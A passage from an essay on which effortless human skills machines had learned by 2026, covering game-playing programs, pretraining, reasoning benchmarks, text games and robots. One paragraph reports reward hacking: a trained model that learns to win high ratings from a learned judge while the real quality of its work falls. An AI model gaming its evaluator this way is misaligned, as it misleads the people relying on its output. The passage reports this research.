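| MuZero (2019) | Rules inside the search | Tree search, legal moves in the actual position, results | Slightly above AlphaZero at Go, level at chess and shogi |

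AlphaGo first learned to predict strong players' moves in about 30 million positions from their games. Its designers also gave it facts they thought useful, such as how many free points surround a group of stones. Asvin G. (2026), in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, divides problem-solving into the knowledge a solver brings and the calculation it does on the case at hand. AlphaGo's network supplied the knowledge by rating moves, and its tree search did the calculation by trying out continuations.

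AlphaGo Zero saw only the stones on the board and began by playing at random. It and its successor AlphaZero improved by repeating four steps:

1. The network looks at a position and gives each move a probability, p. It also forecasts the result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.
2. The tree search tries out continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often. This produces a second set of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than p.
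3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules of the game give the result, z.
4. Training adjusts the network to make (z − v)² − π·log p smaller, along with a small penalty on large connection strengths.

If the program wins after forecasting 0.2, the first term is 0.64, compared with 0.01 after a forecast of 0.9. The second term shrinks as the network's immediate choice of move gets closer to its choice after searching. The next search then starts from a better network.

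DeepMind also trained the newer design on human games. That version predicted human moves better, but the self-taught one overtook it in playing strength within a day and ended up stronger. So human examples were unnecessary in Go.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists all the knowledge about its games that AlphaZero was still given. Its network had a grid layout to match the board. It had the exact rules, which it used to work out the position after each move and to score finished games. The designers also used the typical number of legal moves to set how much it experimented, and the typical length of a game to decide when to declare a long game a draw.

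AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against the program Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Chess programmers objected that the match settings had handicapped Stockfish. In a later 1,000-game match under more normal conditions, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

MuZero searched without using the rules of the game. AlphaZero's search had used them to find the next position, the legal moves and the end of the game. MuZero instead turned the position into a list of numbers and learned to predict how a move would change that list (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). The numbers did not have to describe a board, as long as they led to good predictions of moves, results and rewards. MuZero still relied on game software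 outside the search to determine which moves were legal in the actual position and who had won.

The same program also learned 57 Atari video games from the screen and beat the previous best program in 42 of them. It used 20 billion frames of play for each game, or more than ten years of play at the normal 60 frames a second.

Learning these games therefore turned out not to require expert knowledge, but it did require a clear result and unlimited practice. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, or about 1,400 a second. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, points out that networks trained for chess cannot play Go well, so AlphaZero had to start again from random moves for each new game.

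### Text first, then answers that a program can check

Nobody can simulate a company's next three years 1,400 times a second, so the method that worked for open-ended domains starts with pretraining on text, and often on images with captions. The model reads a passage and gives every possible next word a probability. If it gave the actual next word a probability of p, its penalty is −log₂ p. For example, suppose the passage is "She dropped the glass on the stone floor, and it…" and the next word is "shattered". A model that gave "shattered" a probability of one half has a penalty of 1, and a model that gave it one in a thousand has a penalty of about 10.

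A model can lower its average penalty by learning spelling and grammar, and then by learning that glass is brittle and stone is hard. Cyc's staff had typed in facts like these, which encyclopedias leave out, but nobody has to enter them for the model. Novels, repair manuals and complaints to shops contain the consequences of such facts millions of times, even when the writers have never thought of the rules behind them. Text is a poorer source for skills whose results are rarely written down, such as judging how hard to grip a wet plate.

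Predicting text does not by itself make a model try to be right, because a common mistake is also a likely continuation. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that statistics of text are enough for prediction, but that learning from experience needs an outside signal of which outcomes are good. (This is Shrikanth Narayanan, of the University of Southern California, and not the Arvind Narayanan who doubts Moravec's paradox.)

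Mathematics and programming offer a cheap signal of that kind, because a program can compare an answer with the known one or run the code on tests. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, R1-Zero, that it had trained this way after pretraining. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets a score:

(reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

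Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answers score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. R1-Zero's accuracy on a US school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. This stage of its training used no worked solutions from people.

If all eight attempts are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will succeed at least once in 57% of groups of eight attempts. For a model that solves it one time in a thousand, the figure is 0.8%. This is why pretraining has to come first. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because every game of Go has a winner, however badly both sides play, but random words almost never prove a theorem.

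Most work in open-ended domains has no such check. No program can grade a business plan or a proposal for a peace treaty, and the outcome may take years. Developers can train a second model to imitate people's ratings and use it as the judge, but the first model then learns to get high ratings from the judge, whether or not the work is good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2022, using a larger model in place of human raters. As training went on, the judge's ratings kept rising, while the quality they were supposed to measure rose at first and then fell.

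Some open-ended work can still be scored with a number. Ma and Narayanan imagine an agent that has to earn a given sum on the internet within a fixed time by selling code fixes or small programs, with a person to handle the bank account. The money is easy to count, but it comes in slowly, depends partly on luck, and can be earned by fraud as well as good work, so it is a much worse training signal than the output of a proof checker. How much this matters depends on how well the skills a model learns on checked problems carry over to unchecked ones, which researchers have not settled.

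### Should designers build knowledge in?

Psychologists have long argued that infants do not start as blank slates, and some AI researchers concluded that machines should not either. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), by Brenden Lake and three colleagues, proposed giving machines the "start-up software" of a young child. Infants a few months old expect objects to keep existing when out of sight and treat people as having goals. Lake and colleagues argued that children have these expectations early and use them to learn everything else, whether or not the expectations are inborn.

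Their example was the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. After 924 hours of practice, a DeepMind program scored less than a tenth as much as a person with two hours' practice. People start with a large advantage because they already know what ice, water and a hungry bear are likely to mean. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues at Berkeley measured how much such knowledge helps by redrawing a simple video game so that its ladders, keys and monsters looked unfamiliar. Players took about two minutes to finish the original game and more than twenty to finish the redrawn one.

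Later programs closed much of this gap without built-in physics. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that a version of MuZero, given the same 200 million frames per game as the earlier program, reached a median score about seven times the human level across the 57 games. In 2021 a descendant called EfficientZero reached a median score above the human level on a set of 26 games after the equivalent of two hours of play.

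Gary Marcus, who later joined Lenat in defending Cyc, thinks learners also need symbols, meaning a built-in way to apply one operation to anything. In an experiment from *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), a network learned to copy binary numbers from examples that were all even, and so ended in 0. Given 1111, it answered 1110, whereas people copy the whole number. Both answers fit the training examples, just as "on" and "off" both fitted the lamp, so the difference comes from a bias the learner had before seeing them. Marcus also pointed out in 2018 that AlphaGo Zero did not learn its tree search, which its designers had built in.

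Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, drew the opposite conclusion in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers had built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but progress levelled off, and general methods that could use more computation overtook these programs. He wanted machines that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

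Later measurements fit Sutton's claim fairly well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses experiments in which researchers retrained old language-model designs with and without particular inventions. The inventions they examined made training 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes that help equally at any size contributed the remaining factor of about 2.6. But people still had to invent the changes that scaled well, including the transformer. Sutton's lesson is about which structure to build, and it gives no reason to expect progress without structure.

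The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) pointed out, as Erdil did, that the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. Yet spiders hunt and foals stand up with almost no time to learn. Zador concluded that genes carry compact rules for wiring a brain, and that animals depend on this inherited wiring far more than on clever learning. His argument supports Lake and Marcus in that animals start with a great deal, but all of it must fit in less than a gigabyte. Engineers cannot yet copy these rules, which evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find, because nobody has worked out what they are.

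Researchers have not settled the question. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, ask whether AI should begin with concepts of space, time, quantity and relations. Most of the industry has gone ahead without building in such concepts by hand. But Sutton does not regard language models as clear support for his position, because they depend so heavily on what people have written. In 2025 he and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, argued that agents should learn mainly from their own experience.

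Lake and colleagues seem to have been right that a learner needs a lot of everyday knowledge before it can learn new tasks quickly. Pretraining showed that engineers do not have to write that knowledge themselves or find out how infants acquire it. This matters more for a forecast than who was right, because the text for pretraining was available decades before anyone could have finished a theory of the infant mind.

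### A child's words and a model's words

Pretraining relies on an enormous amount of text. Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 10 to 35 million by the age of five, according to figures in *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023). *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) uses a higher figure of about 50 million by that age, when children handle grammar much as adults do. Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 220,000 times the higher estimate for a five-year-old.

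The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, measures how much a model can learn from a child-sized amount of text. Entrants train their models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. One of the main tests gives the model pairs such as "the girls near the door are laughing" and "the girls near the door is laughing", and counts how often it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing scores 50%, and individual people agree with the expected answer about 90% of the time. Bazin and colleagues report that the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% on 100 million.

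That sounds close to human, but the models do much worse on the constructions that linguists argue about most. From "The dog is barking" and "Is the dog barking?", a learner could infer that questions are formed by moving the first "is" or by moving the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give different results for "The dog that is hungry is barking". Moving the first "is" produces "Is the dog that hungry is barking?", a mistake children do not seem to make. Models trained on up to 100 million words hardly beat chance on questions of this kind. Children evidently start with, or soon acquire, a preference for the second rule that these models lack.

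The contest rules also favour the models. A child hears a sentence once, while entrants may go through their text ten times. The 2024 winner drew a third of its text from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model, so some of what it learned came indirectly from far more than 100 million words.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the most recent full round, which had 32 models. On language tasks, no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winner, and the best one in the 10-million-word track beat it by one point. Adding images did not help. Some models did about as well on sentence pairs as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but they stayed below 60% on a test of everyday knowledge, where guessing gives 50%. Basic grammar seems to need a modest amount of text, and most of the other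 trillions of words that large models train on go towards knowledge of the world.

The 2026 round added Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score on sentence pairs in the new multilingual track was 80.75% in early May, so there was no sign yet of a jump in scores.

Researchers disagree about what these results imply about how children learn. Wilcox et al. (2025) conclude that models can learn robust grammar from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning. Bazin and colleagues are more sceptical, partly because models learn equally well from Wikipedia and from transcripts of speech to children. If models learned as children do, the type of text would probably matter.

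Counting words also leaves out what a child sees. By Moravec's figures, the optic nerve carries about a million signals ten times a second. If each signal is worth one bit, a child receives about 100 trillion bytes through sight in five years of twelve-hour days, more than the roughly 60 trillion bytes of text used to train Llama 3. But blind children also learn to speak well, so sight cannot be the main reason children need so few words.

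Engineers can make up for scarce text with computation, up to a point. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes earlier work which found that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text, but that further repetition helps less. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) got further by training many models on the same 100 million tokens. Each new model learned from the text and from its predecessor's predictions, and the final system combined the models' answers. It did as well as ordinary training would have done with 12.9 times as much text, but it required 960 passes through the data. If that factor held for the largest models, which nobody has shown, a gap of 220,000 would shrink to about 17,000.

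Even a gap of that size doesn't have to hold AI back where the text already exists. Training a model on 11 trillion words takes a company money and a few months, and every copy of the model then benefits. Poor data efficiency matters much more where few examples exist, as when a model must learn how one factory's oldest machine behaves in winter.

### Learning on the job

An employee who works beside that machine learns a little every day. Fellous and colleagues note that people and animals learn over seconds, hours and years, while a language model has only two time scales. Pretraining changes the model's connections slowly and expensively, and they stay fixed while it is in use. When developers simply continue training a model on new material, it tends to lose some of what it had learned, because the same connections support many skills, and adjusting them for one can disrupt others.

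Models can still use new information given in the prompt. A model that reads three examples of a firm's invoices can often fill in the fourth. This ability also depends on prior training. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models did not reliably have it, and cited evidence that the necessary circuits appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

For anything longer, agents keep notes in files and reread them later, like the money-making agent that Ma and Narayanan imagine. Notes work well for a customer's address or a list of past mistakes, but less well for tacit knowledge, because an agent can write down only what it can put into words. Saved examples may capture some of what the notes leave out.

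Developers can also collect records of the work and train the next version on them. This is slower than an employee's daily learning, and somebody has to judge which records show good work. But what one copy learned in one factory can then reach every copy at once, whereas each new employee has to learn it by working with the machine through the winters.

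## 2020 to 2026: which effortless tasks machines learned and which remain hard

A test rarely covers all of an effortless skill, so a machine that matches people on the test may have learned only the part that is easy to score. In 2015, image networks scored higher than a practised person in the ImageNet contest. But ImageNet's photographs came from the internet, where most pictures of chairs show them upright in rooms. In 2019, researchers from MIT and IBM published ObjectNet, a set of 50,000 photographs of household objects in unusual places and at odd angles, such as a chair lying on its back. Networks that did well on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower on the new photographs. Within three years, larger networks that had also learned from captions recovered most of that loss, and one from Google reached 82.7% on ObjectNet in 2022.

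### Sentences and conversations

Machines made similar progress on tests of everyday common sense. Each question in HellaSwag, a test from 2019, describes an ordinary scene and offers four possible continuations. In one question, a woman is outside with a bucket, and her dog is running around to avoid a bath. The right answer is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. In one wrong answer, she climbs into a bathtub with the dog. People chose correctly 95.6% of the time, and the best model of 2019 did so less than half the time. In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 95.3%.

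Holding a conversation is much harder than choosing one of four endings. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran Turing's imitation game with five-minute typed conversations. Interrogators talked to a person and a machine at the same time and then picked the one they thought was human. They picked GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games when the researchers had told it to play a particular character, and in 36% without that instruction. Five minutes of small talk is a weak test of understanding, and the effect of the character suggests that style strongly influenced the interrogators' choices. Still, the Jargon File had counted human language among the AI-complete problems, and by 2025 a machine could converse well enough to fool most people for five minutes.

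### Reading other minds

People constantly work out what others can see, want and believe. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) turned 46 psychological tests of this ability into 8,513 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 22 language models. The best models of late 2025 scored above 80% overall. Most models did well on questions about emotions, sarcasm and white lies, often scoring between 80% and 95%.

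They did far worse on questions about what another person sees. One of these describes a die with pictures instead of numbers. The sun is in place of 1, then come the moon, stars, clouds and an umbrella, and a snowflake is in place of 6. Opposite faces add up to 7. You see the sun, so what does the man on the other side see? He sees the snowflake. Another question puts four objects on a square table:

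| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Far row | Water bottle | Apple |
| Near row | Pencil | Mouse |

For someone standing at the left side of the table, the bottle and the pencil are in the nearest row, with the bottle on the left. The models averaged below 30% on these two types of question. Tong and colleagues report that the human experts agreed completely on the answers, although their table of the annotators' work gives 93.6%. They take the contrast between the experts and the models as a sign of Moravec's paradox.

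The evidence for that is weaker than it looks from the scores. The average covers all 22 models, some of which date from 2023. The models also had to answer with only a letter and no reasoning, so they couldn't write out the first step of the die puzzle, which requires finding the sun's number and then subtracting it from 7. The human experts were graduate students in philosophy and AI, and they could take their time. The models read descriptions, so none of the questions required sight.

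The median score on these questions was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The models seem to have picked particular wrong answers more often than chance would predict. On the table question, one wrong option is the view from the reader's own side, which a model would pick if it did not change its viewpoint.

The models also acquired these skills in a different order from children. In a test for toddlers, a woman grimaces at a cookie, smiles at some broccoli and then asks for more food. A child of about 18 months will hand her the broccoli, even if the child prefers cookies. Qwen-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, got only 5% of questions of this kind right but scored 71% on hidden emotions, which children understand years later. GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the study, scored 96% on hidden emotions but 62% on whether a person who has or hasn't seen something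 knows about it. The training text may explain the difference, because people often write about hiding their feelings but rarely explain that you have to look in a box to know what is inside.

GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, so these scores describe 2025 models. Later models have handled changes of viewpoint in games, but that is only indirect evidence that they would answer Tong and colleagues' questions correctly.

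### Puzzles made to be easy for people

In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published a set of visual puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a program cannot solve it by remembering another one. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair turns into the second, and applies the same rule to a new grid. One published puzzle has green shapes on a black background. A much smaller version, with G for green, Y for yellow and dots for black, looks like this:

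```
first grid       second grid
. G G G . .      . G G G . .
. G . G . .      . G Y G . .
. G G G . G      . G G G . G
. . . . . G      . . . . . G
. . . G G G      . . . G G G
```

The black cell surrounded by green has turned yellow. The lower shape has an open side, so nothing changes there. Solving the puzzle requires the idea of inside and outside, which young children have, but no facts about the world.

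*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a report by the organisation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, states that people need about 30 seconds for a puzzle in this set. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The program that won the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger hardly helped, and in March 2026 models that had to answer without reasoning first still did badly.

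Systems made progress by working on each puzzle before answering. In a 2024 contest, programs that briefly retrained themselves on each puzzle's examples scored 53.5%. OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first well-known models trained to write out long chains of reasoning, made large gains around the same time.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids and made the rules more complicated. When ARC Prize (2025) launched it that March, plain language models scored 0% and reasoning models scored in single digits. At least two people had solved each puzzle, though not necessarily the same two each time. eWeek reported that the average tester got 60%, against 1% for OpenAI's o1-pro. The puzzles require no special training, but they are hardly effortless for people, who took about five minutes on each and, on average, failed two in five.

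By November 2026 the best models had passed both groups of human testers, according to the table of scores in ARC Prize's *Results*:

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| People | 97% and 98% (two testers) | 60% (average tester) | People solved every game |
| Early AI score | About 20% (2020) | 1% | Below 1% |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
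| GPT-6, September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Practice probably explains part of the progress on the grid puzzles. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes something like this happened, whether intentionally or not. During one of the foundation's tests, a Google model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC puzzles use those numbers for the two colours, but the test's instructions had not mentioned the colours or the name ARC. The private puzzles were still new to the model, so it could not have copied the answers, but people who solve one in 30 seconds do so without first practising on a million others.

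### Finding the way in an unfamiliar world

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It has to experiment to find out what the keys do and how to win, then use what it has learned on harder levels, of which each game has at least six. The designers tested the games with up to a million steps of random play to make sure that luck alone would not get anyone past the first level. Players score higher for using fewer actions, so a program that blindly tries everything does badly.

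When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1%. That spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

The result depends heavily on the set-up, as ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard version, a model keeps only the notes it writes between moves, and Astra scored at most 62.7%. The 99.9% came from a version that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. People also keep their train of thought between moves, so the second version is arguably the fairer comparison with them, though the first is better for comparing models from different companies.

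About 500 members of the public had played the games beforehand. For each level, ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the people who completed it. In the version that kept its reasoning, Astra at its highest effort setting used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model had figured out how a game works, it usually played about as efficiently as people. The foundation had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after machines could finish the games.

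Astra's notes looked like algebra. In one game it wrote "9−=(39,4)" to mean that clicking the cell at those coordinates would shorten the mechanism of colour 9. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this vindicating because he had argued for years that machines need symbolic models of the world. The notes support his view that symbols are useful, but they are weaker support for his older claim that designers must build them in, because the model came up with this notation itself, though OpenAI has not explained in detail how the system works. Marcus also warned that nobody knew how robust the ability was, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

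ARC Prize agrees that the games leave out a lot. Their rules never change, each has a definite goal, and nothing in the game changes while the player thinks, advantages that a person crossing a busy station doesn't have.

Text games also require everyday knowledge, such as the fact that a lantern gives light. *Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) tested chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on *Zork*, a text adventure from 1977. The player types commands such as "open mailbox", reads what happens and collects treasures for up to 350 points. Each run lasted at most 500 moves. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with about 75 points, and on average the models completed less than a tenth of the game. Neither detailed instructions nor longer thinking made a difference.

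The models made some mistakes that people rarely would. ChatGPT returned several times to a mailbox it had already emptied. Claude dropped its lantern to mark the way through a maze, then walked into a dark area without it. In another run, it left all its treasures behind to climb a chimney, so it had none to put in the trophy case when it got there. Gerrits concluded that larger models and more data would probably not fix these problems.

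But no people took part in the experiment, and Gerrits acknowledges that 10% might be a reasonable result in a hard game. Affine Layer's *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?* does include a human player, who scored all 350 points in 360 actions. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 222 in a single run of about the same length. All the players had a map and a guide to winning the game, so the comparison mostly tests how well they can follow directions while keeping track of where they are. Affine Layer reports contradictory results for a newer model, gpt-5.4-pro, which scored 15 points according to the table but nearly finished the game according to the text. In another informal test, reported in *Agentic AI gets lost*, ChatGPT's agent mode never scored more than 40 points in ten runs.

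The evidence that later models would do better comes from other games. In April 2026 a blogger wrote a new ten-room text adventure so that no model could have seen a solution. Its main puzzle is a crank that rotates another room, two rooms away. A player in the entrance hall must realise that its north door has to line up with the rotating room's south door. Earlier models often located both rooms correctly but still tried to match north with north, like the models that failed to change their viewpoint at Tong and colleagues' table.

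*claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* reports that Claude Opus 5 completed the game in August in 76 turns, when 48 would have been enough. It found the open passage partly by luck, while checking two wrong theories about the crank, and then corrected its notes. The blogger had built it tools for drawing maps and recording its theories, and had adjusted them the night before. One success with that much help doesn't prove that the model would finish Zork. But the model did notice when its ideas were wrong and drop them, which is the ability Gerrits thought was missing.

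Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a longer test, gives firmer evidence. Models play an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness, which takes an experienced person two to four hours per playthrough. Each model plays ten times, and only the last two playthroughs count, so it can use the first eight to learn. The player has to discover the 21 objectives. In the summer of 2026, fifteen people with varied experience took part under similar conditions, and thirteen finished.

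Early models scored far below an expert and did not improve with practice. Since GPT-6 Astra, the best models have scored higher on average than the median person and have sometimes matched the best human player. Astra's first results relied on a single card that let it avoid much of the difficulty. The best human player had used the same card, but Epoch AI wanted to measure learning in general, so it banned the card and reported Astra's score without it.

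Epoch AI also compared models that had ten playthroughs with models that had two. At first the extra practice did not help, or even made the results worse. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five more objectives from it in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. The models can retain what they learn only in notes and summaries, and an independent audit found that agents often filled their notes with anecdotes and did not correct contradictions. The game also requires very little spatial reasoning, because nearly everything happens on cards.

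### Hands

Most people can fold a shirt or empty a dishwasher while thinking about something else. Robots have improved at both tasks, but measurements of their performance are harder to compare than test scores, and many companies publish mainly videos. In January 2026 the American company Figure published a video of a humanoid robot emptying and refilling a dishwasher in about four minutes without human control. Viewers can't tell from one successful attempt how often the robot failed.

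Three results from 2025 are more informative:

- The BEHAVIOR challenge, a contest at Stanford, tested robot programs on 50 complete household tasks in simulation. The winner scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. The organisers had supplied 10,000 examples in which people completed the same tasks by steering the simulated robot remotely.
- Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, put robots into kitchens and bedrooms that had not appeared in their training. After training in about 100 homes, they did almost as well in a new home as robots that had practised there.
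- The same company later had a robot make espresso drinks for 13 hours and another fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

In BEHAVIOR, a person steering the same simulated body could do the tasks, so the body was good enough for them. This suggests that the control program is a large part of the problem. The espresso robot shows that a learned program can do one job reliably for a working day or longer. No robot in these tests could take over the housework in a stranger's home, which a teenager can do after a short explanation.

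Rodney Brooks, who doubted the cat network out of the same concern with bodies, published an essay against humanoid robots in September 2025. He predicted that over the next 15 years investors would lose a lot of money on them, and that people would mostly forget today's designs. His main argument, according to Deccan Herald, is that people have ways to record, store and share words and pictures, but nothing comparable for what fingers feel. Most of the new companies train their robots on video, and Brooks does not think watching hands can teach a machine what those hands feel. He also will not stand within three feet of a walking humanoid, because the powerful motors it needs make it dangerous if it falls.

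Others in robotics disagree. Researchers told the newspaper that they can add touch sensors or record what a robot's joints measure while a person operates it remotely, though it is unclear whether either will be cheap enough. Pras Velagapudi, of the robot maker Agility Robotics, accepts many of Brooks's points but says a general-purpose robot can be worth having without human dexterity. Brooks expects robots with wheels and several arms, probably built for particular jobs, to work beside people. The two sides may therefore largely agree on what a factory will look like and differ more on whether one machine will be able to do most of what hands do.

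Brooks, who has built and sold tens of thousands of robot arms, is right that data on touch is scarce. But the shortage matters less for jobs that people can already do by remote control with simple grippers and cameras. In those jobs, the robot evidently receives enough information but lacks the skill to use it.

### A proof and a pile of laundry

In 2026 Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, while sorting a stranger's laundry was still a research problem for machines. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude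 and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof filled 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this kind of mixture *strange intelligence*. A strange intelligence has strengths and weaknesses that do not follow the human pattern. It may far surpass people at one task, fail at another that nearly everyone can do, and make surprising mistakes even in a field where it excels. A *familiar* intelligence is simply one that works or behaves like ours. By this standard, an octopus is stranger than a dog, and AI is stranger than either.

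They define intelligence as the ability to use information to reach goals in various surroundings. There are countless goals and surroundings, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. Any single score therefore depends on somebody's choice of weights. An invented example with two skills shows how much depends on it:

| | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 100 | 10 |
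| Handling household objects | 30 | 95 |
| Average, equal weights | 65 | 52.5 |
| Average, handling counts three times as much | 47.5 | 73.75 |

The machine is well ahead of people on one average and well behind on the other, although the abilities of both are the same in each comparison. Neither average shows whether the machine can write a proof or do the laundry.

For the same reason, Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea that AI will rise from below human level to human level and then beyond it. A machine with a strange mix of abilities may never resemble a person overall. If they are right, anyone waiting for that resemblance as a warning could still be waiting long after machines have taken over much important work.

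Their argument also limits what we can conclude from a strange mistake. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people notice nothing, yet an image network gives it an absurd label. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that networks were responding consistently to real patterns in the pictures that people cannot see, so these mistakes are weaker evidence than critics have claimed that the network understands nothing. People have blind spots too, and nobody concludes from an optical illusion that humans lack general intelligence. Likewise, we can't conclude from Claude's abandoned lantern that the model was generally stupid, or from the Riemann proof that it could run a company.

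Language models that do better on one test usually do better on others too, so Epoch AI can combine many tests into one index and use it to predict a model's score at Earthborne Rangers. A single number like this is useful for comparing language models with one another, but much less useful for comparing a model with a person, because different tasks are hard for each. An employer cannot use the index to tell which of a person's tasks the model would fail.

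The unevenness follows a pattern. In the *ARC-AGI-3* report, the foundation says it thinks reasoning models can automate a field under two conditions: the underlying model must know enough about the field, and there must be an exact way to check answers. Mathematics meets both. Household work does not meet the second, because there is no exact test for a tidy room. It also has a problem with the first, because a robot's model has little direct experience of how things feel. Astra's success in unfamiliar games suggests that the first condition may be looser than the foundation thought in the spring, but OpenAI has not said how many similar games the model was trained on.

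### How long the closed gaps took

Machines were poor at vision for four decades before the ImageNet gap closed in three years. The later gaps also closed quickly once a method had started to work:

| Skill, as tested | Method and the year it began to work | Level with people | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs | Large networks on graphics chips, 2012 | 2015 | 3 |
| Everyday common sense in text | Pretrained transformers, 2018 | 2023 | 5 |
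| Grid puzzles | Training models to reason, 2024 | 2026 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar video games | Training models to reason, 2024 | 2026 | 2 |
| Household handling | Pretrained models that control robots, 2023 | Not yet | More than 3 |

The starting years are easy to choose in hindsight. Neural networks existed decades before 2012, and at the time nobody could be sure which of many promising methods was the right one. The table is also biased towards fast cases. A gap that takes thirty years to close after the right method appears would still be open, so it would have no number in the last column.

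Each row describes a test, which usually covers only part of the skill behind it. A model that names the objects in a photograph may still misread an unusual scene, and learning a board game from its own notes doesn't show that a model can learn a trade by watching someone. Handling physical objects is the clearest remaining gap, since robots fall short even on the tests.

A lack of data may keep that gap open longer than the others. Physical Intelligence trained its household robots on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in homes. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 700 million hours to read the text Meta used to train Llama 3. The household robots also learned from text, pictures and data from other machines, which made up over 97% of the examples in the first phase of their training. But very little of that material captures touch, such as the feel of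 a wet plate starting to slip.

Companies can collect more data by putting robots to work. Ten thousand robots working ten hours a day would record 36.5 million hours in a year. Customers would have to find the robots useful enough to want ten thousand of them, so it matters whether Velagapudi is right that a robot with clumsy hands can do enough useful work to justify its cost.

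## 2012 to 2026: forecasts drawn from the size of the gap, and how they fared

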